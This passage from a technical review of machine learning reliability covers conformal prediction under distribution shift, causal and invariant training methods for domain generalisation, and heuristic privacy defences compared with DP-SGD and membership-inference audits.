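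More basically, the developer needs a value for the distance, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it without correct labels from the new setting. A developer who has such labels can use them better by measuring coverage directly or recalibrating. In the simplest case, recalibrating on 99 fresh labelled examples restores the full 90 per cent guarantee for later inputs that are exchangeable with them, without an estimate of how far the data have moved.

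Bounds based on other measures of distance also require assuming a limit on the shift. One example is *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026), which replaces missing labels with the network's own guesses. Its bound uses the classifier's loss on the old data and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. The paper also derives an adjustment to the threshold from the theory, but the adjustment is a heuristic. It reduced the loss of coverage on image datasets but produced larger prediction sets.

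So the bound rarely gives a number a hospital could put in a safety case. It is more useful when the speed of change is known to be limited, as with slow sensor wear, or when labels arrive late. A hospital that learns the correct diagnosis only after six months cannot recalibrate on this week's patients, but it can give recent cases more weight and state how much drift its claim allows.

Conformal prediction has one clear advantage over temperature scaling and over the Bayesian networks that failed on pixelated images. Its theory specifies when the guarantee lapses, so developers can check in advance whether their plan for using the system would cause this. However, the output may not show that the guarantee has lapsed. In the experiment on aircraft wings, the ordinary intervals were as wide on the shifted data as on the unshifted data, although they missed the true value nearly twice as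 often.

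## Invariant and causal methods against ordinary training

Conformal prediction adjusts only the output the user sees. Another family of principled methods changes the training so that the network relies on patterns that should survive a distribution shift. These methods address domain generalisation, in which a developer has data from several domains, such as hospitals or cameras, and wants a model that works in a domain nobody has sampled yet.

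### The argument for predicting from causes

Many of these methods rest on a causal argument. A structural causal model describes how each variable arises from its direct causes and some random noise. If the mechanism that produces the label stays the same, the label's distribution given its direct causes also stays the same, even when other mechanisms change. A predictor that uses only those causes therefore stays valid, but one that relies on features that result from the label, or merely accompany it, may not.

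Suppose the severity of a lung disease, $Y$, equals a worker's exposure to dust, $X$, plus noise with variance 1. A blood test, $Z$, equals the severity plus independent measurement noise, also with variance 1. Predicting severity from exposure alone, its cause, gives an average squared error of 1. The best prediction from both is the average of $X$ and $Z$, with an error of 0.5. If a new hospital's blood-test machine reads $c$ units too high, the error of the combined predictor rises to $0.5 + c^2/4$, while the error of the causal predictor stays at 1. Including the blood test therefore reduces error only while $c$ is below about 1.4, and the combined predictor's error grows without limit as $c$ increases.

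Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general form of the result:

$$\theta^{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb E_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big].$$

$X$ stands for all the features, $\ell$ is the loss, and $Q$ ranges over every distribution that interventions of any size on the features could produce. The causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error over these distributions. This result assumes that the features include all the direct causes of the label and that the new domain differs from the old ones only through such interventions. The causal predictor may not be the best choice when the shift is mild, as in the blood test example.

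### Three training objectives

Write $R_e(f)$ for the average loss of predictor $f$ in training domain $e$, and $E$ for the number of domains. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss in the worst domain or group:

$$\text{ERM: }\min_f \frac1E\sum_e R_e(f)\qquad\qquad \text{Group DRO: }\min_f\max_e R_e(f)$$

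Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds dataset shows the difference. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). A classifier that uses only the background gets 95 per cent of these right but misclassifies every bird in the two small groups. Another classifier might get 90 per cent right in each group. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it would select the first classifier, with 5 per cent against 10. Group DRO minimises the error of the worst group, so it would select the second, with 10 per cent against 100.

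Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to find stable features without a list of causes. The network has two parts: $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and $\beta$ is a linear classifier that uses them. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac1E\sum_e R_e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \beta\in\arg\min_{\beta'}R_e(\Phi,\beta')\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible in every training domain. If the blood-test machines at two training hospitals give different readings, no single formula that uses the test is best in both, so IRM should drop the test and keep exposure. The exact problem is very hard to solve, so in practice developers add a penalty, $\lambda\|\nabla_\beta R_e(\Phi,\beta)\|^2$, which is zero when $\beta$ is at the optimum for domain $e$. They must choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$.

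### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used its own test suite, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same networks, the same data augmentation and 20 random trials of its settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

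They also varied how a developer picks the settings, such as by using held-out data from the training domains or data from the test domain, which a real developer would not have. The table shows percentage accuracy in the unseen domain. In Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the relationship between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next.

| Data used to pick settings | Tested on | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
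|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | All seven datasets | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| | Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Test domain | All seven datasets | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| | Colored MNIST | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they picked the settings. Their ordinary training also beat the previously published results, probably because they used a larger network, stronger augmentation and more careful tuning than earlier researchers had. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from this work that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

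IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST, but only with settings picked on the test domain. On the other six datasets, it was about 1.8 points behind ordinary training even with settings picked that way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They added that every method here, ordinary training included, relies on an untestable assumption about how the domains are related.

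*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found a smaller advantage for IRM on Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72 per cent and ordinary training 69, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91 and 90.

### How invariant risk minimisation can fail

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that invariant risk minimization can fail for reasons other than poor tuning. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and others have a relation that changes with the domain.

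A developer wants to tell cows from camels and measures body shape, grass and fencing in each photograph. The table gives the average of each measurement for cows. Camels have the same averages with the opposite sign, and every measurement has independent noise with variance 1.

| Place | Shape | Grass | Fencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training place A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Training place B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
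| New place | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Grass is informative only in place A and fencing only in place B, so IRM should reject both. But their sum averages 2 for cows in both places. Given shape and this sum, the same linear classifier is best in A and B, which satisfies IRM's condition. It adds all three numbers and answers "cow" if the total is positive. It is right 96 per cent of the time in training, against 84 per cent for shape alone, so IRM selects it. In the new place, where the camels stand on grass, it is right only 28 per cent of the time. Ordinary training of a linear classifier on equal amounts of data from A and B would produce the same rule.

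A third training place resembling the new one would have prevented this, because no combination of grass and fencing is equally informative in all three. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than unstable features. With fewer domains, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the correct one. That predictor may ignore the stable features altogether. In the example, a predictor that uses only grass and fencing is right 92 per cent of the time in training and 8 per cent in the new place.

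For non-linear networks, extra domains give less protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and behaves like an ordinary network everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, it can match the ideal predictor on all but about four in a million training examples, so the IRM penalty is nearly the same for both. On a domain far enough from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinary network on almost every input. If the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong about 97 per cent of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

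DomainBed had already shown that IRM gained little over ordinary training, but not whether better tuning would help. The proof identified a cause that tuning cannot remove and described the test data that would expose it. Here theory helped find the weakness of a method that itself came from theory. A developer can also apply the linear result before training, by comparing the number of domains with the number of features that might be unstable. A photograph could have thousands of such features, while several DomainBed datasets have only four to six domains.

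*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to other theory-based methods. The usual guarantees need conditions such as training domains that cover every combination of stable and unstable features, and nobody can verify these conditions with a handful of domains. Generalisation also requires the network's internal features to keep all the stable information about the label, and methods that pursue the guarantees may discard some of it by forcing those features to look alike in every domain. Vuong and colleagues argue that ensembles, including those that average weights from one training run, help to preserve this information. They offer this explanation after ensemble methods had already beaten ordinary training by a wide margin, and the explanation for deep ensembles' success at estimating uncertainty also came afterwards.

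### Causal features on 16 tabular tasks

IRM has to learn which features are stable. Nastl and Hardt tested the causal argument more directly by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each naturally divided into domains.

For each task, the researchers consulted earlier research to judge which features were causes of the outcome and which were effects. The diabetes task had 25 features and used racial groups as domains. Four features counted as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added others such as diet and weight, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six others, such as high blood pressure, counted as effects of the disease. The researchers then trained standard and specialised models on each set, about 42,000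 in all.

Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new domains on all 16 tasks. Models trained on the wider causal set came second, and those trained on the strict causal set came last. Accuracy also fell less from familiar to new domains with all the features than with the strict set, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. The strict set often carried little information, and in seven tasks its models mostly predicted the most common label. Even adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where the researchers could test this.

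On the eight tasks with enough domains to run them, IRM and four related causal methods never improved on standard models trained with the wider causal set. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none clearly beat the full set, and the exceptions all came from a task that involved predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested helped on that task, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

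Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not contradict the theorem, but the results suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. They also offer a reason why ordinary training does well. If domains differ only in how common each type of person is, the best prediction for each person is the same everywhere, and a model with more information about that person has the advantage.

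### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the test did not fairly assess the causal argument. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, while the relation hardly changed for many non-causal features. Either the labels were wrong, or unmeasured causes were interfering.

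They also built an artificial case in which the outcome is $y = ax + s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r + \text{noise}$. The causal feature is $x$, the non-causal features are $\mathbf r$, and $s$ is 1 in training. With all features, the model did better when $s$ stayed at 1 and worse when it flipped to −1. For a single non-causal feature, with $a$, $b$ and all variances equal to 1, the squared errors are easy to work out:

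| Value of $s$ in the new domain | All features | Causal feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The non-causal correlation has to lose half its strength before the causal predictor catches up.

The reply explains the results well, but it offers developers little reassurance. Nastl and Hardt had the research literature and a medical practitioner to consult. If they could not identify the stable causes of well-studied outcomes, a developer with a less familiar problem is unlikely to do better.

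A related criticism is that the image benchmarks probably mostly test the wrong kind of shift for IRM. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In diversity shift, the new inputs come from a region that training did not cover, but the process behind the data is unchanged. In correlation shift, which IRM is meant for, a misleading correlation in the training data weakens or reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves noted that in six of their seven datasets the domain probably affects only what the images look like, not how they relate to the labels. The exception is Colored MNIST, the only dataset where IRM showed a large advantage.

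Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift in the data can reveal that a model relies on misleading correlations. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* had already found that, roughly, these correlations must reverse or become much weaker in the test data. Most leading benchmarks fail this requirement, judging by how closely accuracy on shifted data follows accuracy on familiar data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube would score well on similar images but miss untreated patients, who most need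 the diagnosis.

When benchmarks contain strong misleading correlations, a robust method can do much better than ordinary training. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 38.9 per cent on Waterbirds, 6.6 per cent on Colored MNIST, and 49.5 per cent on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender. The method had an advantage over domain generalisation methods because it used a few unlabelled examples from the new domain. Most of the competing methods also used such examples but still gained little, and some did worse than ordinary training.

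DomainBed and the 16 tabular tasks are therefore good evidence about the shifts developers commonly meet but weak evidence about rare reversals, which may matter more for a safety claim. IRM, the method with the most direct theoretical motivation, has no guarantee against such reversals either.

### Bounds for domains nobody has seen

Some recent work aims to calculate how badly a given predictor could do in a new domain, instead of training one that should do well there. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start from data in the known domains and a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the new one. They then look for the predictor's highest error consistent with both.

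The search is possible because hidden mechanisms reduce to a finite list when the variables take only a few values. If $X$ and $Y$ are both binary, $Y$ can respond to $X$ in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as $X$, or the opposite. Pairing each response with each value of $X$ gives eight combinations, and any mechanism amounts to a probability distribution over them, however complicated its hidden causes. The method searches these distributions for the worst one that fits. For larger problems it uses neural networks and gradient descent, which might miss the true worst case and give a bound that is too low.

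Jalaldoust and colleagues also give an example against simply preferring causes. The label has ten observed causes and one hidden cause. Feature $W$ reveals the hidden cause in the training domains but is pure noise in the new one. Feature $Z$ is an effect of the label, and its mechanism never changes.

| Predictor | Error, first training domain | Error, second training domain | Error, new domain |
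|---|---|---|---|
| Observed causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Observed causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causal predictor is stable but mediocre, and the best predictor for the new domain uses no causes. A developer needs the diagram to tell that $Z$ is safe and $W$ is not, because both predict well in the training domains. The bound is only as trustworthy as the diagram, which the training data cannot fully check.

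Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, offers a guarantee that needs no causal diagram. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the new domains exceeds the training error by at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2EN}}+C\rho,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples per domain and $\beta$ measures how much the model's training error changes when one domain is replaced. Stronger regularisation can make $\beta$ smaller. The second term depends on the distance between the training domains and the new ones, and Zheng acknowledges that nothing can be done about it during training. For a loss between 0 and 1, this term equals $2\sqrt2$ times the average distance, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 0.83. An average distance of 0.1 already adds 0.28 to the bound, and above 0.35 the bound rules nothing out. It has the same weakness as the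 conformal bound for unknown shifts.

In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who has plenty of old data, a small number $n$ of labelled examples from the new domain, and a list of $k$ sets of features that might be stable. For linear regression, they proved that the developer can match the performance of the best feature set on the list if that set's error in the new domain is lower than the others' by at least roughly $\log k / n$, provided that there are enough old data and the distribution of inputs has not shifted too far. If the differences are smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the list. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between feature sets, so partial causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain is very different from the old ones.

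## Heuristic privacy defences against differential privacy

The bounds for new domains depend on how far those domains are from the training data, which a developer rarely knows. Differential privacy doesn't require this distance, because its guarantee holds for any training data and any attacker, as long as the training program does what the proof describes. But it reduces accuracy and adds computing time, so researchers have also proposed defences that lessen these drawbacks but have no proof.

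### What ε limits

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, and someone with access to the model wants to know whether Anna's record was among them. If all the patients had the same disease, the answer reveals her diagnosis. Let $D$ be the data with her record and $D'$ the same data without it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised training method $\mathcal M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

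$$P(\mathcal M(D)\in S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\mathcal M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that Anna's record hardly changes the probability of any result. The term $\delta$ allows for a small chance of failure and should be less than one divided by the number of records.

The definition directly limits an attacker's success. Let $S$ be the set of trained models that would lead the attacker to claim that Anna's record was used. The left-hand probability is then the true positive rate (TPR), which is how often the attacker makes this claim when it is true. The probability on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), which is how often the attacker makes it when it is false. So

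$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

If an attacker makes a false claim only 0.1 per cent of the time, and we ignore $\delta$, they can detect Anna's record at most 0.27 per cent of the time when $\varepsilon=1$. The limit rises to 5.5 per cent at $\varepsilon=4$ and to above 99.9 per cent at $\varepsilon=8$, which rules out almost nothing. These limits apply however unusual Anna's record is, and even if the attacker has the model's weights and controls all the other records.

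### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. Each ordinary step computes the slope of the loss, called the gradient, from a batch of examples. Abadi and colleagues changed the step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch.
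3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a chosen limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise, and divide by the expected batch size $L$.
5. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
6. After training, calculate the total privacy cost of all the steps, which gives $\varepsilon$ for a chosen $\delta$.

Steps 3 and 4 together compute

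$$\tilde g=\frac1L\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

With $C=1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. Anna's record can therefore move the sum by at most 1. If $\sigma=4$, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in every direction, so it largely hides her contribution.

The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the proof as well as the training. For one setting with 10,000 steps, the best earlier theorem gave $\varepsilon\approx9.34$, while a sharper analysis by Abadi and colleagues gave 1.26. The algorithm and its real privacy were the same. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the earlier bound barely limits an attacker's true positive rate, while the sharper one caps it at about 0.35 per cent.

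### Why an average can hide a complete leak

A heuristic defence has no $\varepsilon$, so its developers measure privacy with a membership inference test. Researchers train many models, some with a given example and some without it, and learn how the models' behaviour differs. They then use this difference to guess whether another model's training data included the example. LiRA, which most researchers treat as the strongest test, uses the model's confidence in the correct label.

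Most evaluations report the share of all training examples that the test identifies at a low false positive rate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, used an extreme example to show what this average can miss. Their "name and shame" defence ignores everyone in the data except one target, and outputs 1 if the target is there and 0 if not. Over a dataset $D$ with $|D|$ examples, any attack then satisfies

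$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the attack beats guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points. The defence therefore passes the average-case test, even though anyone who sees the output knows for certain whether the target was in the data. Adding more people to the dataset improves the defence's score but doesn't make the target any safer.

Real networks have a milder form of this problem. Aerni and colleagues examined 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test identified 4 per cent of training images on average, but identified the most exposed image 99.9 per cent of the time. The most exposed images were wrongly labelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

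Training 20,000 networks for every defence would take too much computation. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 "canaries", examples designed to be about as exposed as the worst real one, and trained 64 networks, each with a random selection of them. Using the 500 most exposed real images would have given a figure of only 63 per cent, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

### Five heuristics and a tuned baseline

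Aerni and colleagues tested five heuristic defences:

- HAMP trains a network to be less confident, then replaces its stated confidence with random values that preserve only the order of the labels.
- RelaxLoss keeps the average loss of each training batch from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data. A final network then learns to copy their predictions, using for each example only networks that never saw it.
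- Data-free distillation trains the final network on synthetic images, with labels from a network that did see the private data.
- Self-supervised learning learns features from unlabelled images and uses the labels only to train a last layer. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

They tuned the defences and a DP-SGD baseline for privacy while requiring at least 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Earlier evaluations had compared these heuristics with versions of DP-SGD that were at most 80 per cent accurate. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns give the share of training examples identified at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

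| Method | Accuracy | Standard test, average image | Adapted test, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| HAMP | 88.0 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA | 92.9 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon\approx3{,}558$ | 88.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
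| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon\approx1.8\times10^8$ | 91.1 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon\approx1.1\times10^9$ | 91.8 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

Data-free distillation ranked best among the heuristics on the average-case test but second worst on the canaries. Its final network was not trained on any private images, but the labels on its synthetic training images still carried private information. HAMP had done well partly because it hides the confidence values that LiRA relies on. A test that checked only whether the predicted labels were right identified nearly three times as many ordinary images as LiRA did. The figures for self-supervised learning are not strictly comparable with the rest because they are based on an attacker with direct access to part of the network.

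SELENA's designers proved that its group of 25 networks reveals nothing about an example to someone who queries them only on that example. But the final network also learns from the group's predictions on other images, and its prediction on a near-duplicate can pass on what the group memorised. Wrongly labelled canaries were identifiable 13.8 per cent of the time without a duplicate in the training data, 52.7 per cent when a duplicate was included half the time, and 99.7 per cent when it was always included. Aerni and colleagues found such pairs in CIFAR-10, though the designers had thought them unlikely in practice.

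### Protection without a meaningful bound

At about 88 per cent accuracy, DP-SGD exposed the canaries about a tenth as often as HAMP, the best heuristic. However, DP-SGD's formal guarantee was worthless, because $\varepsilon\approx3{,}558$ allows the attacker's true positive rate to be up to $e^{3558}$ times the false positive rate. The measured ratio was 27, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 3.3.

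The bound therefore cannot explain the good result, but the mechanism designed to make a bound possible probably can. Differential privacy is defined in terms of each single example's influence, so DP-SGD limits that influence at every step. The heuristics mostly control something else. RelaxLoss, for instance, controls a batch's average loss, which can stay high while the network memorises one image. Aerni and colleagues compared complete training methods, so their results don't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise.

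DP-SGD at these settings is itself a heuristic, because only tests support its use. A stronger attack might find more leakage, and the comparison covers a single image dataset. $\varepsilon$ was also not a useful guide to where the protection would fail. Between the last two rows of the table it rose sixfold, though neither value gives a meaningful guarantee, while the canaries' exposure rose from 9.5 to 63.2 per cent. At the higher $\varepsilon$, SELENA was more accurate than DP-SGD and left the canaries less exposed. Such high accuracy may require a network to memorise some rare examples, in which case no defence could fully protect them.

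Existing analyses of DP-SGD are already tight for worst-case data, so better accounting alone cannot close the gap between 3.3 and 3,558. Aerni and colleagues suggest that a theory of natural data might give a useful bound. Such a bound would depend on assumptions about the data, which differential privacy currently does not require.

### When the code does not match the proof

Membership tests can also check a formal guarantee. If an attack's success exceeds the limit for the claimed $\varepsilon$, the claim is false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this test to audit backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. The published implementation reached 98.9 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, and its claimed $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 was about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

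The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one wrongly labelled digit. Their attack detected the extra digit in 4,922 of the models that had seen it and raised a false alarm for 174 of the others. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 would allow only about 216 detections with that many false alarms. After allowing for chance, the auditors concluded with near certainty that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79. A thousand models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claimed 0.21.

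The error came from dividing by the batch size twice. The program averaged the loss over 4,096 examples, which divided each example's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. The code then divided the assumed influence of each example by 4,096 again, making the noise 4,096 times too small. Correcting this made the model much less accurate, so the apparent advance had depended on the error. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other implementations.

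An audit can refute a privacy guarantee but cannot confirm one, because an attack that fails on one example might succeed on another. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines audits that save computing by training only one model, and discusses evidence that they can also underestimate the true privacy loss for some algorithms.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined the programs' internal workings instead. They ran each program on two datasets that differed by one record, using the same random numbers, and checked whether the record affected anything that the noise did not cover. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. One program removed extreme values from the data but then did its calculation on the original data. Another added no noise under certain settings. A third used its privacy budget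 twice but reported only one use, so the true $\varepsilon$ could be double the stated one.

They also found that Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, can leak the size of the dataset, which matters mainly when the dataset is small. They found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, though they stopped examining each implementation at the first error.

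These errors do not undermine the theorems, but they show that a guarantee for an algorithm applies to a program only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. This assumption is at least easier to check than most in machine learning. Comparing two runs of a program takes far less work than measuring how much a hospital's future patients differ from its past ones.

### Whether ordinary good training is enough

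Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) make the best recent case for heuristics in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. They argue that earlier tests attacked networks that had overfitted far more than a careful developer would allow. They added standard remedies for overfitting, such as stronger data augmentation, and then also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent, again at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

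| Training | Accuracy | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|
| Usual set-up | 93.6 | 10.3 |
| Remedies for overfitting | 94.1 | 2.7 |
| Remedies and ImageNet pretraining | 97.0 | 0.5 |

Privacy improved without any loss of accuracy. But the privacy figures are averages over all the images, and name and shame also passes tests based on such averages. Each network had about 25,000 training images, so 0.5 per cent means the test identified about 130 of them, when guessing would identify 25. The averages don't show whether the test identifies some of those images almost every time. DP-SGD can also start from a network trained on public data, so the last row doesn't show that heuristics have an advantage over it.

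The attack was also less reliable than it had seemed. In a test where one candidate in ten was a real member, the attacker had to set a much stricter threshold without seeing the target's training data. About 91 per cent of the candidates it flagged as members were real members after the remedies, and 71 per cent after pretraining. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated the training 12 times with different random seeds, only 7.6 per cent of the images flagged in any run were flagged in all 12. A separate review, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), concludes that such attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions, and that using them to measure privacy risk leads developers to sacrifice accuracy for needlessly strong defences.

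An attacker who is right 71 per cent of the time leaves Anna some room for denial. The instability between runs helps her less, because a hospital usually releases only one model. If that model exposes her, it doesn't matter that a retrained one might have exposed someone else.

The instability also makes targeted protection harder. In *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024) used LiRA to find the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 images and treated them differently in training, including by adding noise to their gradients. They report at least ten times lower risk with no significant loss of accuracy. Like DP-SGD, this heuristic uses gradient noise, but it requires identifying the images to protect in advance. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found that vulnerability rankings were fairly stable across their 12 repeated runs, though less so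 for the few most exposed images.

Other recent experiments suggest that DP-SGD protects well even with loose guarantees. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that membership attacks on image classifiers did about as well as guessing at every $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 8. *DIME* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion models. Five attacks, including a new one that clearly beat the others on an unprotected model, fell to near chance at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 4 and 10. These are also average-case measurements. At $\varepsilon=1$ the formal guarantee still limits what an attacker can learn about the most exposed person, but at 8 or 10 it adds almost nothing to what the tests show.

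### Language models

Companies often adapt a general language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own text. A method called LoRA takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that LoRA protected sensitive details almost as well as DP-SGD, which takes up to 20 times as long as ordinary training. They measured privacy by how badly a model predicted the names, phone numbers and similar details in its training text, and checked the result with planted examples.

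*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) contradicts this. With both LoRA and full fine-tuning, planted examples reached the maximum exposure score, and membership attacks had an AUROC above 0.80. Adding differential privacy sharply reduced the exposure. The two teams used different set-ups, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. LoRA restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but not how far one example can push them in those directions. Its protection may therefore depend on details such as the length of training.

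Heuristics did better in a comparison on medical text. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on German hospital records and synthetic financial documents, then tried to make them reproduce people's names. They compared DP-SGD, at $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 8, with three heuristics. The first made a trained model unlearn certain names, the second discouraged memorising names during training, and the third taught the model to prefer text with names masked.

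Unlearning and preference training balanced privacy and usefulness more consistently than DP-SGD, and protected better when the attacker sampled many answers. DP-SGD training was unstable, but on hospital discharge summaries it reduced one measure of leakage by more than 60 per cent, the most of any method. Unlike the heuristics, it also did not need a list of names to protect.

The 60 per cent figure is weak evidence about memorisation because the measure counts any output that matches a name somewhere in the data, including lucky guesses. In one version of the test, a small model produced 9,638 matches before it saw the records and 11,754 after fine-tuning. The models trained with DP-SGD also sometimes repeated themselves, which could have reduced the number of matches without improving privacy.

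Better tests for language models are also appearing. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes having a language model write unusual canaries that suit the private text. When a company shares synthetic text in place of the original, the auditor trains a second model on the synthetic text and checks whether that model has picked up the canaries. This tests the assumption that failed for data-free distillation, that synthetic data are safe because they contain no original examples.

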